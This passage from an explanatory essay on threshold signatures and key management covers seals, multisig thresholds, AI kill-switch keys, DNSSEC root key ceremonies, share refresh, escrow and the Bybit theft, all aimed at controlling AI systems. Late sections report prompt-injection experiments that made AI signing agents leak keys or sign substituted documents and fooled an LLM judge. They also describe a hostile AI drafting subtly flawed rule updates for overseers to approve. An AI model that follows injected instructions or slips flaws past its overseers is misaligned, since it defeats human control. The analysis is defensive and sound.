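Porechna's answer to that problem is to leave the signatures alone and split something else. Each member signs an approval with an ordinary key, and the members also jointly produce a "seal", a number that depends on the operation they are approving. The formula for the seal is

σ = k₁x + k₂

where x is a digest of the operation and its details, and k₁ and k₂ are secret numbers that the members share by Shamir's method. The verifier accepts the operation only if at least t signatures are valid and at least t members' shares produce the seal. It holds no secret itself. It checks each share against a commitment, a kind of sealed record that the members published during setup. Members reveal their shares of k₁ and k₂ when they approve, so each pair of secrets is good for one operation only, and the members prepare a large batch in advance.

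Porechna proves four guarantees for this design:

- **Authorisation.** Fewer than t compromised members cannot get an operation accepted.
- **Secrecy.** Fewer than t compromised members learn nothing about any pair of secrets that nobody has used yet.
- **Binding.** An approval is valid for one operation and one pair of secrets, so nobody can replay it or attach it to a different operation.
- **Attribution.** Every accepted approval identifies the member who gave it, and nobody can frame an honest member.

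These properties are useful for an AI constraint. Binding would defeat the warehouse AI that re-sent an old speed limit. The seal also helps against theft. Under multisig, a thief who copied t signing keys would have full control, but with the seal the thief would still lack the shares, which members would normally store separately from their keys. This protection doesn't cover secrets on which a robbed member has already approved something.

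All four guarantees concern what an attacker can do without enough members. According to Porechna's table of attacks, an adversary who compromises t or more members can authorise an operation, because this is the intended threshold.

The attacker wins Porechna's security game by getting an operation accepted when fewer than t members count as having approved it. Compromised members count as approving everything, and an honest member counts as approving whatever they signed. If t members are compromised, every operation counts as approved, so the attacker cannot win. The definition therefore guarantees nothing in that case, and the definition of a secure signature has the same limit.

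Suppose seven officers control the warehouse rules and five must agree. An attacker bribes four of them and shows the false brake test results to a fifth, who is honest. All five approve the 60 km/h limit. Under the definition, the honest officer's approval counts with the four bribed ones and meets the threshold, so the system has worked correctly. Porechna acknowledges this, writing that the threshold is "an assumption about member independence that no authorization cryptography replaces".

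The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the system is set up. A real briber would study the holders first and approach the most promising. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to consider these adaptive attackers. In their example, a protocol might give all its power to a small group that is hard to guess in advance. It would look safe against an attacker who must choose targets beforehand, but fail against one who waits until the group is announced. Porechna leaves adaptive attacks as an open problem. Every design here also assumes that the verifier runs its checks as specified, which is a fair assumption for a well-made chip.

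### Misuse and blocking

None of the four guarantees ensures that the holders can act when they need to. Under "security with abort", a dishonest participant may be able to halt the process but not forge a signature or learn the key. Brandão and Peralta accept this as long as availability isn't critical, but it is critical for a chip that stops when its licence expires.

Misusing a key takes at least t of the n holders. Blocking its use takes at least n − t + 1 holders who refuse to sign, lose their shares or can't be reached, because that leaves at most t − 1 who can sign.

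| Scheme | Holders needed to misuse the key | Holders needed to block it | Bad holders it withstands, whichever they try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| n-of-n | n | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, making misuse harder makes blocking easier by the same amount. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) describes how requiring every holder puts availability at risk, while setting the threshold far below the number of holders puts secrecy at risk.

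Adding holders can protect a key better against both loss and theft. If any t of n holders can rebuild the key, withstanding f bad holders, whatever they try, requires t to be at least f + 1 and at least t of the holders to be honest, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Shamir recommended n = 2t − 1, which protects equally against loss and theft. With 3-of-5, the key survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who copies two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it. But someone has to find, train and protect each added holder, and the extra holders improve security only if the same bribe or lie wouldn't work on several of them.

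The table also assumes that each holder has one share. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, with three shares needed to sign. That may suit a company, but an attacker can then misuse the key by winning over the president alone. In a treaty where large states have several votes, an attacker needs only the smallest group of states whose votes add up to t, and that group may have far fewer than t members.

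### Different thresholds for different acts

Whether misuse or blocking is worse depends on what the key permits and what happens if nobody uses it. In Wang and colleagues' design, blocking a new rule usually does little harm because the old one stays in force, while a reckless new rule could kill people. That is a reason to set a high threshold, such as 5-of-7 or even unanimity. But if a new rule would close a dangerous gap, blocking it leaves the gap open.

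When a key keeps a system running, the risk is different because holders can do harm by not signing. If hospitals depend on chips whose licences expire every week, three holders in a 5-of-7 scheme could shut the chips down, whether they refused to sign or were too ill to. A 3-of-7 threshold would raise the number needed to block renewal from three to five. But the same licence might also keep a dangerous training run going, and three bribed holders could then renew it. Aarne and Petrie's one-signature extensions raise the same conflict.

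One solution is to set a separate threshold for stopping. Suppose seven holders control a powerful AI, and it takes five of them to release it from some restriction but only two to order it to stop. An attacker would have to win over five holders to get the AI released, and win over or silence 7 − 2 + 1 = 6 to prevent a stop. If stopping also required five, winning over or silencing three would be enough to prevent it. The lower threshold makes sense where a mistaken stop loses some work but a mistaken release could be irreversible.

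In the split-key scheme in *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a single key controls both talking to the AI and cutting it off. Holders cut the AI off by destroying enough shares to make the key unusable, so the power to block, a nuisance in most schemes, is the safety mechanism here. If the threshold among nine holders rises from five to seven, talking to the AI takes seven of them, and cutting it off takes only three instead of five.

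Making the AI easy to stop also creates risks. If restarting counts as a release, two of the seven holders can halt the AI, and three can refuse to restart it until someone meets their demands. Where lives depend on the system, a false alarm may be a disaster. One compromise would be to let two holders order a short pause that ends automatically unless more of them confirm it, but an attacker who could keep the others from confirming would then only have to wait for the pause to end.

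Separate thresholds are easy to build with counted signatures, since the verifier can read the type of command and require two signatures for a stop and five for a release. An ordinary threshold signature fixes the threshold t when the holders create their shares, so each threshold needs its own key. Porechna suggests that the seal could enforce a threshold that rises with the value of a transaction, but the security proofs cover only a fixed t.

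## How are keys created, replaced and recovered?

A threshold scheme protects a key once each holder has a share. Before that, someone has to create the key, and later someone may have to replace it if it is stolen or recover it if it is lost. The people who do these jobs can have power over the key that t and n don't reflect. For instance, a technician who copies the key when it is created can later use it without anyone else's help.

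The internet's root key is a useful case because its owners publish a lot about how they manage it. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to protect against false addresses. Internet providers and companies around the world run programs called validating resolvers, which check these signatures, all starting from the public half of the root key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the key through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which an ICANN affiliate runs.

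### Creating and using the root key

Staff create and use the root key at formal ceremonies in secure facilities. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key stays inside hardware security modules, except for encrypted copies. Activating a module takes three of seven "crypto officers", who must come from organisations independent of ICANN and of Verisign, the company that signs the contents of the root zone. The root key signs only a short list of keys, including Verisign's. This limits each organisation's day-to-day role, but anyone who stole the root key could add their own key to the list.

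IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* also has separate roles for the person who runs the ceremony, the people who control the safes, and the witnesses. After the ceremony, IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs. IANA (2026) reported that outside auditors had, for the sixteenth time in a row, found no exceptions in its handling of the root key.

When staff create a key, they make encrypted copies for each facility, seal them in tamper-evident bags and carry them there by hand. They can't use the key until every copy has arrived. If they lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A second key encrypts the copies. Seven other outsiders, the "recovery key share holders", each keep a share of it, and any five of them can rebuild it. Once a year, each holder must prove that they still have their share.

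The crypto officers, by contrast, hold no shares of the root key. *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an IANA guide, explains that each officer brings an ordinary metal key that opens a safe deposit box and gives access to the credentials for signing. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. Because the PIN is public, security depends on the safes and the people in the room.

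If the officers can't come and time is running out, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows ICANN's staff to drill open the boxes, as long as they film it. If staff can't reach the facilities either, they may generate a temporary root key elsewhere. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate decides when a situation is serious enough for these measures.

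The exception is reasonable because, with a 3-of-7 quorum, five absent officers could otherwise stop the signing, and a pandemic could easily keep five people at home. But it makes the quorum a rule that staff must follow, not one that the cryptography enforces. Dishonest staff could also break into the boxes. They would have trouble hiding the holes, so the quorum helps detect their misconduct more than it prevents it.

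### Two changes of the root key

Replacing a key, which DNS engineers call a rollover, is harder than creating one because it affects millions of people who have never attended a key ceremony. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, staff add the new public key to the root zone and sign it with the old key, and resolvers that update automatically begin to trust the new key after it has appeared there for 30 days.

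This procedure lets whoever has the current key, including a thief, name its successor. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a thief would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers trusted the false key, which gives the real owners time to notice.

ICANN first planned to change the root key on 11 October 2017. Two weeks before, it postponed the change because newly available reports from resolvers showed that too many trusted only the old key. The change took place on 11 October 2018, with only minor disruption. Operators who had not updated their resolvers had kept the old key in service for another year, although they had no vote in any key ceremony.

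The second change was also slow. IANA now aims for a new key every three years, but each of the first two was in use for about eight. ICANN attributes the delay partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted the ceremonies, and then to new hardware security modules. These required a new key, so a key that staff had already created never went into service.

| Key | Created | Signed the root zone | What became of it |
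|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked in January 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | IANA plans to revoke it in January 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since October 2026 | In use |

IANA's records show that KSK-2024 took over on schedule on 11 October 2026, 21 months after it first appeared in the root zone. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

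The known failures were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes forum posts from an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, leaving emails stuck, and from a user whose router firmware contained only the old key. These posts don't show how common the problem was, but they do show that 21 months' notice didn't reach every verifier.

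KSK-2017 no longer signs anything, but resolvers will trust it until it is revoked. During those three months, a thief with a copy of the key could still produce signatures that resolvers accept.

### Replacing a key in an emergency

A planned rotation needs a working old key to introduce the new one. A lost key can't sign anything, including a notice of its own revocation. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers this case. Staff would discover the loss at the next ceremony at the latest, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. They would have 48 hours to publish a new key, and resolver operators would then need at least 30 days' notice to install it by hand. If each step took its full time, one day of signatures would remain.

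In such an emergency, ICANN's committee and managers would choose the new key without using the old one to authorize it, and thousands of resolver operators and software companies would decide whether to believe the announcement. An impostor with a convincing announcement could get operators to install the wrong key without having any secret key. Staff can guard against this by publishing the new key through several channels, though operators in a hurry may check only one.

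If the key is stolen rather than lost, staff must revoke it, and they can still use the key itself to do so. Until the revocation reaches the verifiers, the thief can sign anything staff can sign.

### Public keys built into hardware

DNS resolvers can learn a new key because they are online, and somebody can log in and repair any that miss the change. An AI chip held by an owner who wants to escape a constraint may be offline, and there may be nobody who can log in and repair it.

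If a chip's firmware contains the public key, as in Petrie's 2024 licence design, replacing the key means installing new firmware. The chip accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it, so the manufacturer decides whose licences the chip will accept. A regulator might require five officials to sign every licence, but this would achieve little if one engineer at the manufacturer could sign firmware that contained a different regulator's key. Aarne and Petrie's expiring firmware updates at least require chips to be updated regularly, and each new version can contain a new key.

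In Petrie's 2025 off-switch design, the public key is wired into the chip, so the manufacturer can't change it. But if the matching private key is stolen, the regulator's only remedy is to replace the chips.

A designer could wire a few spare public keys into each chip and let a message signed with a spare secret key retire the main key. IANA similarly publishes each new root key about two years before it is needed. But someone has to guard every spare secret key for as long as the chips last, and a thief who took one could retire the genuine main key. Requiring signatures from two spare keys would reduce that risk. The larger problem is that the chip's owner can block the message. This is worse if the owner also has a stolen copy of the main key and can make licences with it.

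The 30-day wait that protects resolvers doesn't help an isolated chip, which receives only what its owner sends it and so can't keep checking the genuine root zone during the wait, as a resolver can.

### Refreshing the shares

In a refresh, the holders replace their shares with new ones. The key and its matching public key stay the same, so the refresh does not involve the verifier. Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues (1995) worked out how to do this in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, which builds on Shamir's scheme.

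Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the shares 1, 6 and 11 of the secret 13, taken from the line 13 + 5x modulo 17. To refresh them, they add a line that equals zero at x = 0, here 3x. The sum is 13 + 8x, which still gives 13 at x = 0.

| Holder | Old share | Added | New share, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (x = 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben (x = 2) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Chloe (x = 3) | 11 | 9 | 3 |

Ana and Ben recover the secret as before, by taking twice her share minus his. That gives 2 × 4 − 12 = −4, which becomes 13. If a thief copied Ana's old share in March and Ben's new one in April, the same formula gives 2 × 1 − 12 = −10, which becomes 7 instead of 13. The thief can't correct the error, because every possible secret fits these two shares for some choice of the added line.

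That protection disappears if the thief knows the added line was 3x, since adding 3 to Ana's old share gives her new one. So no single person should choose the line. Instead, each holder picks a random line through zero and privately sends each of the others the line's value at their point. If Ana chose 6x, Ben 4x and Chloe 10x, the lines would add up to 20x, which equals 3x modulo 17.

A dishonest holder could use this step for sabotage. If Ben secretly chose 4x + 1, the new shares would produce 14 instead of the real key. Once everyone had deleted their old shares, the real key would be lost unless Ben explained what he had done. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, which lets the others check that his line passes through zero without learning its slope.

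They also show how to replace a lost share. Suppose Chloe's laptop fails and she loses her new share, 3. If Ana and Ben sent her their shares, she could work hers out, but she would also learn the secret. So they first disguise their shares by adding a random line that is zero at Chloe's position, for example 2(x − 3). This adds 13 to Ana's share and 15 to Ben's, so Ana sends 4 + 13 = 17, which becomes 0, and Ben sends 12 + 15 = 27, which becomes 10. Chloe extends the line through these two values one more step and gets 2 × 10 − 0 = 20, which becomes 3. If she follows the line back to x = 0, she gets 7, which is not the secret.

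Ana and Ben still have to decide whether the person asking for help is really Chloe. An impostor who fools them receives a valid share without breaking into anyone's computer. Recovery procedures often have this weakness because they exist for people who have lost their usual way of proving who they are.

### The limits of a refresh

Herzberg and colleagues divide time into epochs, each ending with a refresh. They guarantee that the key stays secret if an attacker captures fewer than t holders in each epoch, even if the attacker captures every holder at some point over the years. A holder whom the attacker controls during a refresh counts as captured in both the old epoch and the new one. Honest holders must also delete their old shares, since forgotten backups of t holders' shares from the same epoch would reveal the key.

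Shorter epochs give an attacker less time to collect t shares. But each refresh requires the holders to be in contact, and a share kept offline in a vault is safer partly because nobody handles it often.

The assumption suits attacks on computers, where an intruder may control a server for a week but has to start again once its owner reinstalls the software. But people who have taken a bribe or come to believe a false argument don't necessarily stop cooperating with the attacker at the end of the month.

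Suppose seven officers hold shares with a threshold of five and refresh them every month. An attacker who copies one officer's share each month and then loses access never has more than one current share, but an attacker who wins over one officer each month, and keeps them, holds five current shares in the fifth month. The refreshes don't stop the second attacker because the corrupt officers receive valid new shares each time. The others could leave a corrupt colleague out of the next refresh, but they would first have to detect the compromise within an epoch and know who it was.

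| What has happened | Effect of a refresh | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied fewer than t shares | The copies become useless | The copies become useless once verifiers reject the old key |
| A thief has rebuilt the whole key | None, because the key is the same | The thief can't make acceptable new signatures once verifiers reject the old key |
| Holders have signed a dangerous rule that the verifier hasn't loaded | None | The verifier refuses the rule if it has already dropped the old key |
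| A holder remains corrupt | None, unless the others leave that holder out | None, unless the new key has different holders |

Neither measure undoes a command that a machine has already carried out or hides an output that somebody has already decrypted. The option in the last column is not available for Petrie's wired-in key. Refreshing the shares can still protect that key against slow theft, but refreshing is pointless once anyone has rebuilt the key.

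### The lost key of 2025

Key holders can also defeat a scheme by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill seven posts. Decrypting the result required all three trustees, who each held part of the key material. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his private key, so the society could not decrypt the result. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the society's explanation that the arrangement was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

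Nobody could decrypt the tally, and the society had to hold the election again. Yung co-wrote *Proactive Secret Sharing*, so it would be hard to blame a lack of expertise. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

For the new election, the society adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees, as Turner reported for the technology site Digit. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. It now takes two lost keys to block a result, but two trustees can also collude to read votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent. This seems a reasonable trade-off for an election among colleagues.

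A yearly inventory like IANA's might not have helped, depending on when the trustee lost the key. If he lost it before voting opened, a simple test would have revealed the loss in time for the trustees to make new keys. Once members had encrypted their votes, decrypting them required the old keys.

The society could at least ask its members to vote again. If the operators of an encrypted AI lost its decryption key, they would have to train another AI unless they had kept a readable copy, and keeping one would defeat the purpose of encrypting it.

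### Backups and escrow

A backup protects against losing a key, but anyone who can use the backup becomes another key holder. Suppose five of seven warehouse officers must cooperate to use a signing key, but a complete copy is in a safe that one manager can open. An attacker then needs to corrupt only the manager, so the real threshold is one. Encrypting the copy helps only if the people who can decrypt it are as hard to corrupt as the officers.

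IANA protects its backups so that a thief who takes only a backup can't read it. To restore one, staff need either a hardware security module that already contains the second key or five of the seven recovery share holders, none of whom may work for ICANN or Verisign. Even so, two groups of outsiders now need protection instead of one, as do the couriers and the staff who guard the bags.

Governments have often wanted a similar arrangement for other people's keys. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a user's decryption key, or some other means of reading the data, so that police can obtain it with a warrant. In the 1997 paper *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and eight other computer scientists and security specialists argued that escrow creates a new route to the data outside the user's control. It exposes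 users to dishonest insiders at the escrow agency, and a large collection of keys is worth far more to a thief than any single key.

Most of the same people wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) after governments renewed their demands. It added that many systems now delete their encryption keys soon after use, so that a later theft doesn't expose old messages. Guaranteed access would undo that protection, because somebody would have to keep those keys or an equivalent means of access. Both reports rest on engineering judgement, since nobody had run such a system on the scale that governments wanted. They also concern access that users never asked for, and a holder who makes a careful backup avoids many of the drawbacks they describe. But the point about extra routes applies to any copy, including a backup.

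The 1997 report treats signing keys differently from decryption keys. People may have a good reason to back up the key to stored data, because losing it means losing the data. Someone who loses a signing key can usually make a new one and tell others to use it, whereas a spare copy lets whoever finds it forge signatures. This reasoning holds only if the key can be replaced. An AI chip with a wired-in public key would never accept a new one, so Petrie advises keeping encrypted backups. Making the public key permanent protects the chip from its owner, but it also leads to extra copies of the secret key and more people who must guard them.

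## Can key holders know what they are approving?

An honest holder with a well-guarded key can still sign something harmful by mistake. The danger is greatest in blind signing, where the signer approves something whose real content they cannot see or understand. Most of the evidence comes from cryptocurrency thefts, which are useful cases because the transactions are public, investigators have published some of the attackers' code, and the holders had strong reasons to be careful.

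### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept over 400,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet ran on software from a supplier called Safe and released money only after three people had signed. Cyfrin Updraft's *Case Study Bybit Hack* puts the total number of authorized signers at six.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff began what they thought was a routine transfer from this wallet to an online one. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what happened next from the attackers' code. The attackers had already taken over the computer of a developer at Safe. They then planted malicious code on Safe's website, where it stayed from 19 to 21 February, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The site worked normally for everyone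 else. But when a Bybit signer approved a transaction from the cold wallet, the code took four steps:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer saw on the screen.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different command and sent that to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key.
3. When the signer pressed "approve" on the device, the device signed the attackers' command.
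4. The code put the original transfer back beside the new signature, so the next signer probably saw a normal transfer on the website too.

The signers believed they were authorising one payment. The attackers' command resembled a payment because it called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero. But this function overwrote the stored address of the wallet's program, which contained the rule about signatures, so the signers were in effect authorising a new set of rules. Once Ethereum had checked the three valid signatures and run the command, the wallet followed a program chosen by the attackers, who could then empty it without further approval.

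Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion, and Rivas and colleagues put it at more than $1.4 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The attackers removed their code from Safe's website two minutes after the theft, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. The security company Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

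Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. In his account, which CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises, every signer saw the false display at Safe's real web address, so checking the address could not have exposed the attack. Zhou did not verify the data on his hardware wallet before he signed.

### Why more signers did not help

Bybit needed three approvals, but all three signers used the same website, so the attackers had to falsify only that site. This is a common cause, meaning one event or influence that compromises several holders at once. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given display. If three signers use independent displays, the chance that the attacker controls all three is one in a million. If they share a display, the chance is 1%, however many signers there are.

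Extra signers make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem. If each one independently had a 10% chance of spotting the false command on a hardware wallet, three signers would catch it 27% of the time and six would catch it 47% of the time. But at Bybit the chances were probably not independent, because every signer had just seen the same reassuring page.

The hardware wallets might not have helped even a careful signer. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and false requests as a device could have shown them. Both were largely unreadable strings of characters, and the most important difference was that the false request had a 1 instead of a 0 in one field. Bybit had deliberately signed a request with a 1 in that field the month before. Some hardware wallets would have displayed less than this.

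Using separate computers doesn't fully protect key holders if one attacker can infect them all. In the 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, malware on several developers' laptops displayed Safe's usual page while their hardware wallets signed malicious transactions in the background. According to The Block, a news site, the thieves gained control of the shared wallet and took $50 million.

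A larger theft in October 2026 used a related method but apparently did not deceive any human signer. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, mostly within about 20 minutes. TRM Labs concluded that the attackers had compromised the systems that authorise transactions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Binance $6.3bn hack explained* (2026). Binance had found no leak of its private keys, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). These early findings may change, but if they are right, replacing human signers with software does not solve the problem, because the software also needs a reliable way to tell whether a request is genuine. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026), a response to the Binance theft, warns that a threshold scheme has the same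 weakness if every participant trusts one compromised approval service.

### Three gaps between a request and its effects

Key holders can misunderstand a request in several ways, which need different remedies. In a display gap, the screen shows something other than the data the key will sign. In a readability gap, the screen shows the right data, but the holder cannot interpret it. In a foresight gap, the holder understands the data but does not foresee the effects of signing it. At Bybit, Safe's website had a display gap. The hardware wallets received the real command, so a signer who looked at their wallet faced a readability gap instead.

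Experienced users also have trouble understanding what they are signing. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, three-quarters of whom had used cryptocurrency wallets for over a year. When deciding whether to trust a request, 64% relied mainly on a familiar interface or brand, and only 32% on data they could verify. In a second study, 30 people decided which simulated requests to sign. Forty per cent would have signed a phishing request, and on average the group rated it as slightly less risky than an ordinary login. The participants had no real money at stake and were not professional custodians, so the exact figures may not apply to a regulator's staff.

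The warehouse vehicle illustrates a foresight gap. Suppose the safety officer receives a rule that reads "limit 10 km/h within 5 metres of a person, 40 km/h elsewhere". The text is short, clear and correctly displayed, and the rule seems sensible. But if the loaded vehicle can slow by only 3 metres per second each second, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If somebody steps out 5 metres ahead, the vehicle will still be moving at about 35 km/h when it reaches them.

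The same gaps appear when holders approve a new version of an AI model, usually in a more severe form.

| Gap | New speed rule | New version of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The screen shows "limit 10 km/h", but the key signs "limit 60 km/h" | The screen shows the name of the tested version, but the key signs another file |
| Readability | The rule arrives as machine code | The file consists of billions of numbers |
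| Foresight | The vehicle cannot brake in time | The model passes its tests but behaves differently in use |

### Matching the approval to the data

A holder can guard against a false display by checking the request on a second screen that shares as little as possible with the first. Ideally the second screen runs software from a different supplier and works directly from the data the key will sign. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* similarly recommends validating each transaction through several independent channels.

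The chip in the Governable AI design receives only digests, so it could not act as a second screen. The holder has to trust the signing terminal to display the right rule, although that terminal is offline and would be much harder to tamper with than Safe's website. It would be better if the signing device received the whole rule file, displayed it and calculated the digest itself. Syed and colleagues similarly require that signers not accept an unexplained digest from the requesting system.

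Holders can also agree on the exact text in advance. Each one calculates the file's hash on their own computer, and later signs only if the device displays the same hash. They have to compare the whole hash, because the first four and last four characters of a hexadecimal hash have only about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker can keep making trivial changes to a dangerous file, such as adding spaces, until those eight characters match, which might take an ordinary computer minutes or hours.

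Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this kind of advance commitment with AI agents that sign documents for their operators. They gave three language models signing tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. When the key was in an ordinary file, the attack extracted it in 22% of trials. Moving the key into hardware reduced this to zero, because there was no key file to read. But with hardware protection alone, the attack could still get the agents to use the key without extracting it, and they signed the wrong document in 22% of the trials where the attack tried to substitute one.

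Sambrook and Sovio then had the operator record the hash of the intended document before the agent read anything. The software would sign only that document, and none of the 144 attacks succeeded with all the protections in place. This result follows from how hashes work, so it should also hold for more capable models, as long as nobody tampers with the software or the recorded hash.

The operator must know the exact document in advance, though. An operator who tells an agent to sign whatever needs signing in an inbox cannot supply a hash, so the system asks a person to approve each request. Sambrook and Sovio report no successful attacks here either, but only because nobody answered and the requests timed out, so they did not test whether a person would have noticed the substitution. They also warn of approval fatigue, where people who get too many requests start to approve them without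 looking. For AI rules, a hash agreed at a meeting works well for a quarterly update but much less well for an emergency one, because the holders may first see the text minutes before they have to sign. In either case, the hash does not protect against a bad rule that the holders have agreed on.

### Making the data readable

Bybit's requests used EIP-712, a message format that lets a device show each field by name. This helped less than it could have because the dangerous part was a second command inside one of the fields, and the format does not translate nested commands. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. It would have had no command for running outside code, so the signers could not have overlooked one.

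This seems a good principle for AI rules too. If a rule file can contain only speed limits, a holder can read all of it, and signing it can never replace the controller's software. But regulators cannot use such a language to respond to a danger its designers did not anticipate. In Aarne and Petrie's chips, by contrast, new rules arrive as firmware and can change almost anything.

Governable AI's rules are in near-ordinary language, which is much easier to read than firmware. However, the device applies the interpreter's translation rather than the text the holder read. If a rule limits speed "near" people, the holder may have 10 metres in mind while the interpreter uses 5.

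Firmware needs a different remedy, because hardly anyone can read machine code. In a reproducible build, each holder's engineers separately compile the same readable source code. If they all get the same file, and its hash matches the one on the signing device, the firmware is probably faithful to the source. This would be especially useful to rival states, since none would have to trust a file another had compiled. The check can still fail if all the engineers use the same compromised compiler, and it does not show that anyone has understood the source code.

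A reproducible build helps much less with an AI model, which has no source code that explains its behaviour as a program's does. Training produces the model's numbers. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the first run and might not give identical numbers, because small rounding differences can accumulate. A key holder can use a hash to confirm that a model is the one testers examined, but has to rely on the testers to know what it does.

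Syed and colleagues try to make approval depend on effects as well as exact data. Independent software translates each transaction into its effects and compares them with what the customer confirmed. It puts a request on hold if it cannot interpret one of the effects. Changing the wallet's own program requires a separate procedure, and ordinary payment approvals can never authorise it. This would have addressed the specific trick at Bybit. In tests, a prototype rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 good ones, but all were simplified artificial records, and the prototype did not have to interpret real transactions.

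The effects of a payment are easier to list than those of an AI rule. A payment has a recipient, an amount and a fee. The effects of a rule such as a speed limit depend on the brakes, the floor, the load and the people in the building.

### Foreseeing the effects

A formal check is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of it covers. It can be far more thorough than a human reader, but it covers only the property that someone chose to check. If engineers check that the vehicle's limit is always 10 km/h within 5 metres of a person, the dangerous rule passes, because the limit drops on time even though the vehicle's speed does not. If they check that the vehicle never hits anyone at more than 10 km/h, the rule fails, as long as the model includes the brakes.

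With formal checks, people have to state the right requirement instead of predicting every effect. For a vehicle, stating the requirement is usually easier. But Wang and colleagues want rules that stop an AI from threatening society, and nobody knows how to write that as a precise property.

Adding rules makes a policy's effects harder to predict because rules can interact. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 200 rules form 19,900. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, and would still miss problems that involve three rules at once. Frequent updates leave less time for this work, and the ten-minute policy updates that Dalrymple suggested would leave almost none. The author of an update has no such time limit, so a hostile AI that helped draft one could search through thousands of innocent-looking versions for one with a useful flaw. The holders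 would have only a few minutes to examine the version it chose.

Designers can limit how much harm any approval does when holders cannot reliably foresee its effects. Syed and colleagues give each wallet a spending budget that applies even to requests with valid approval. When they deliberately compromised the source of customer instructions in their prototype, malicious requests got through, but the budget capped total spending. A warehouse controller could similarly refuse to raise the speed limit by more than 2 km/h a week, regardless of who signs. This would reduce the damage from all three gaps, but it would also delay a legitimate increase. A small change to an AI model is harder to define, since changing a few of its numbers might alter its behaviour a great deal. Holders could instead approve the new model for a few machines first.

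### Relying on an AI to explain the request

A holder with an hour to review 200 rules will probably ask an AI system for a summary. Good explanations help. Qin and Duan built a program that translates signing requests into plain language and adds warnings. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately and found the work less demanding than those who used a standard wallet.

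But a holder who relies on a summary is approving the summary while the key signs the file, which creates a new display gap. In Sambrook and Sovio's experiments, for example, a small language model acted as a judge, comparing each signing request with the operator's instructions. It received the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents. When the operator had asked for contract.txt, the judge blocked all 60 attempts to substitute appendix_b.txt, but none of the 60 attempts to substitute a file named contract_v2_final_approved.txt.

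A more capable judge that read the whole file would probably do better. But this judge had a perfect record until the attacker chose a more plausible name, so tests with less plausible names can overstate a judge's reliability. People also tend to check less when they think software is checking for them. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, points out that security alerts discourage users from examining transactions themselves, so users are likely to trust a malicious request that triggers no alert.

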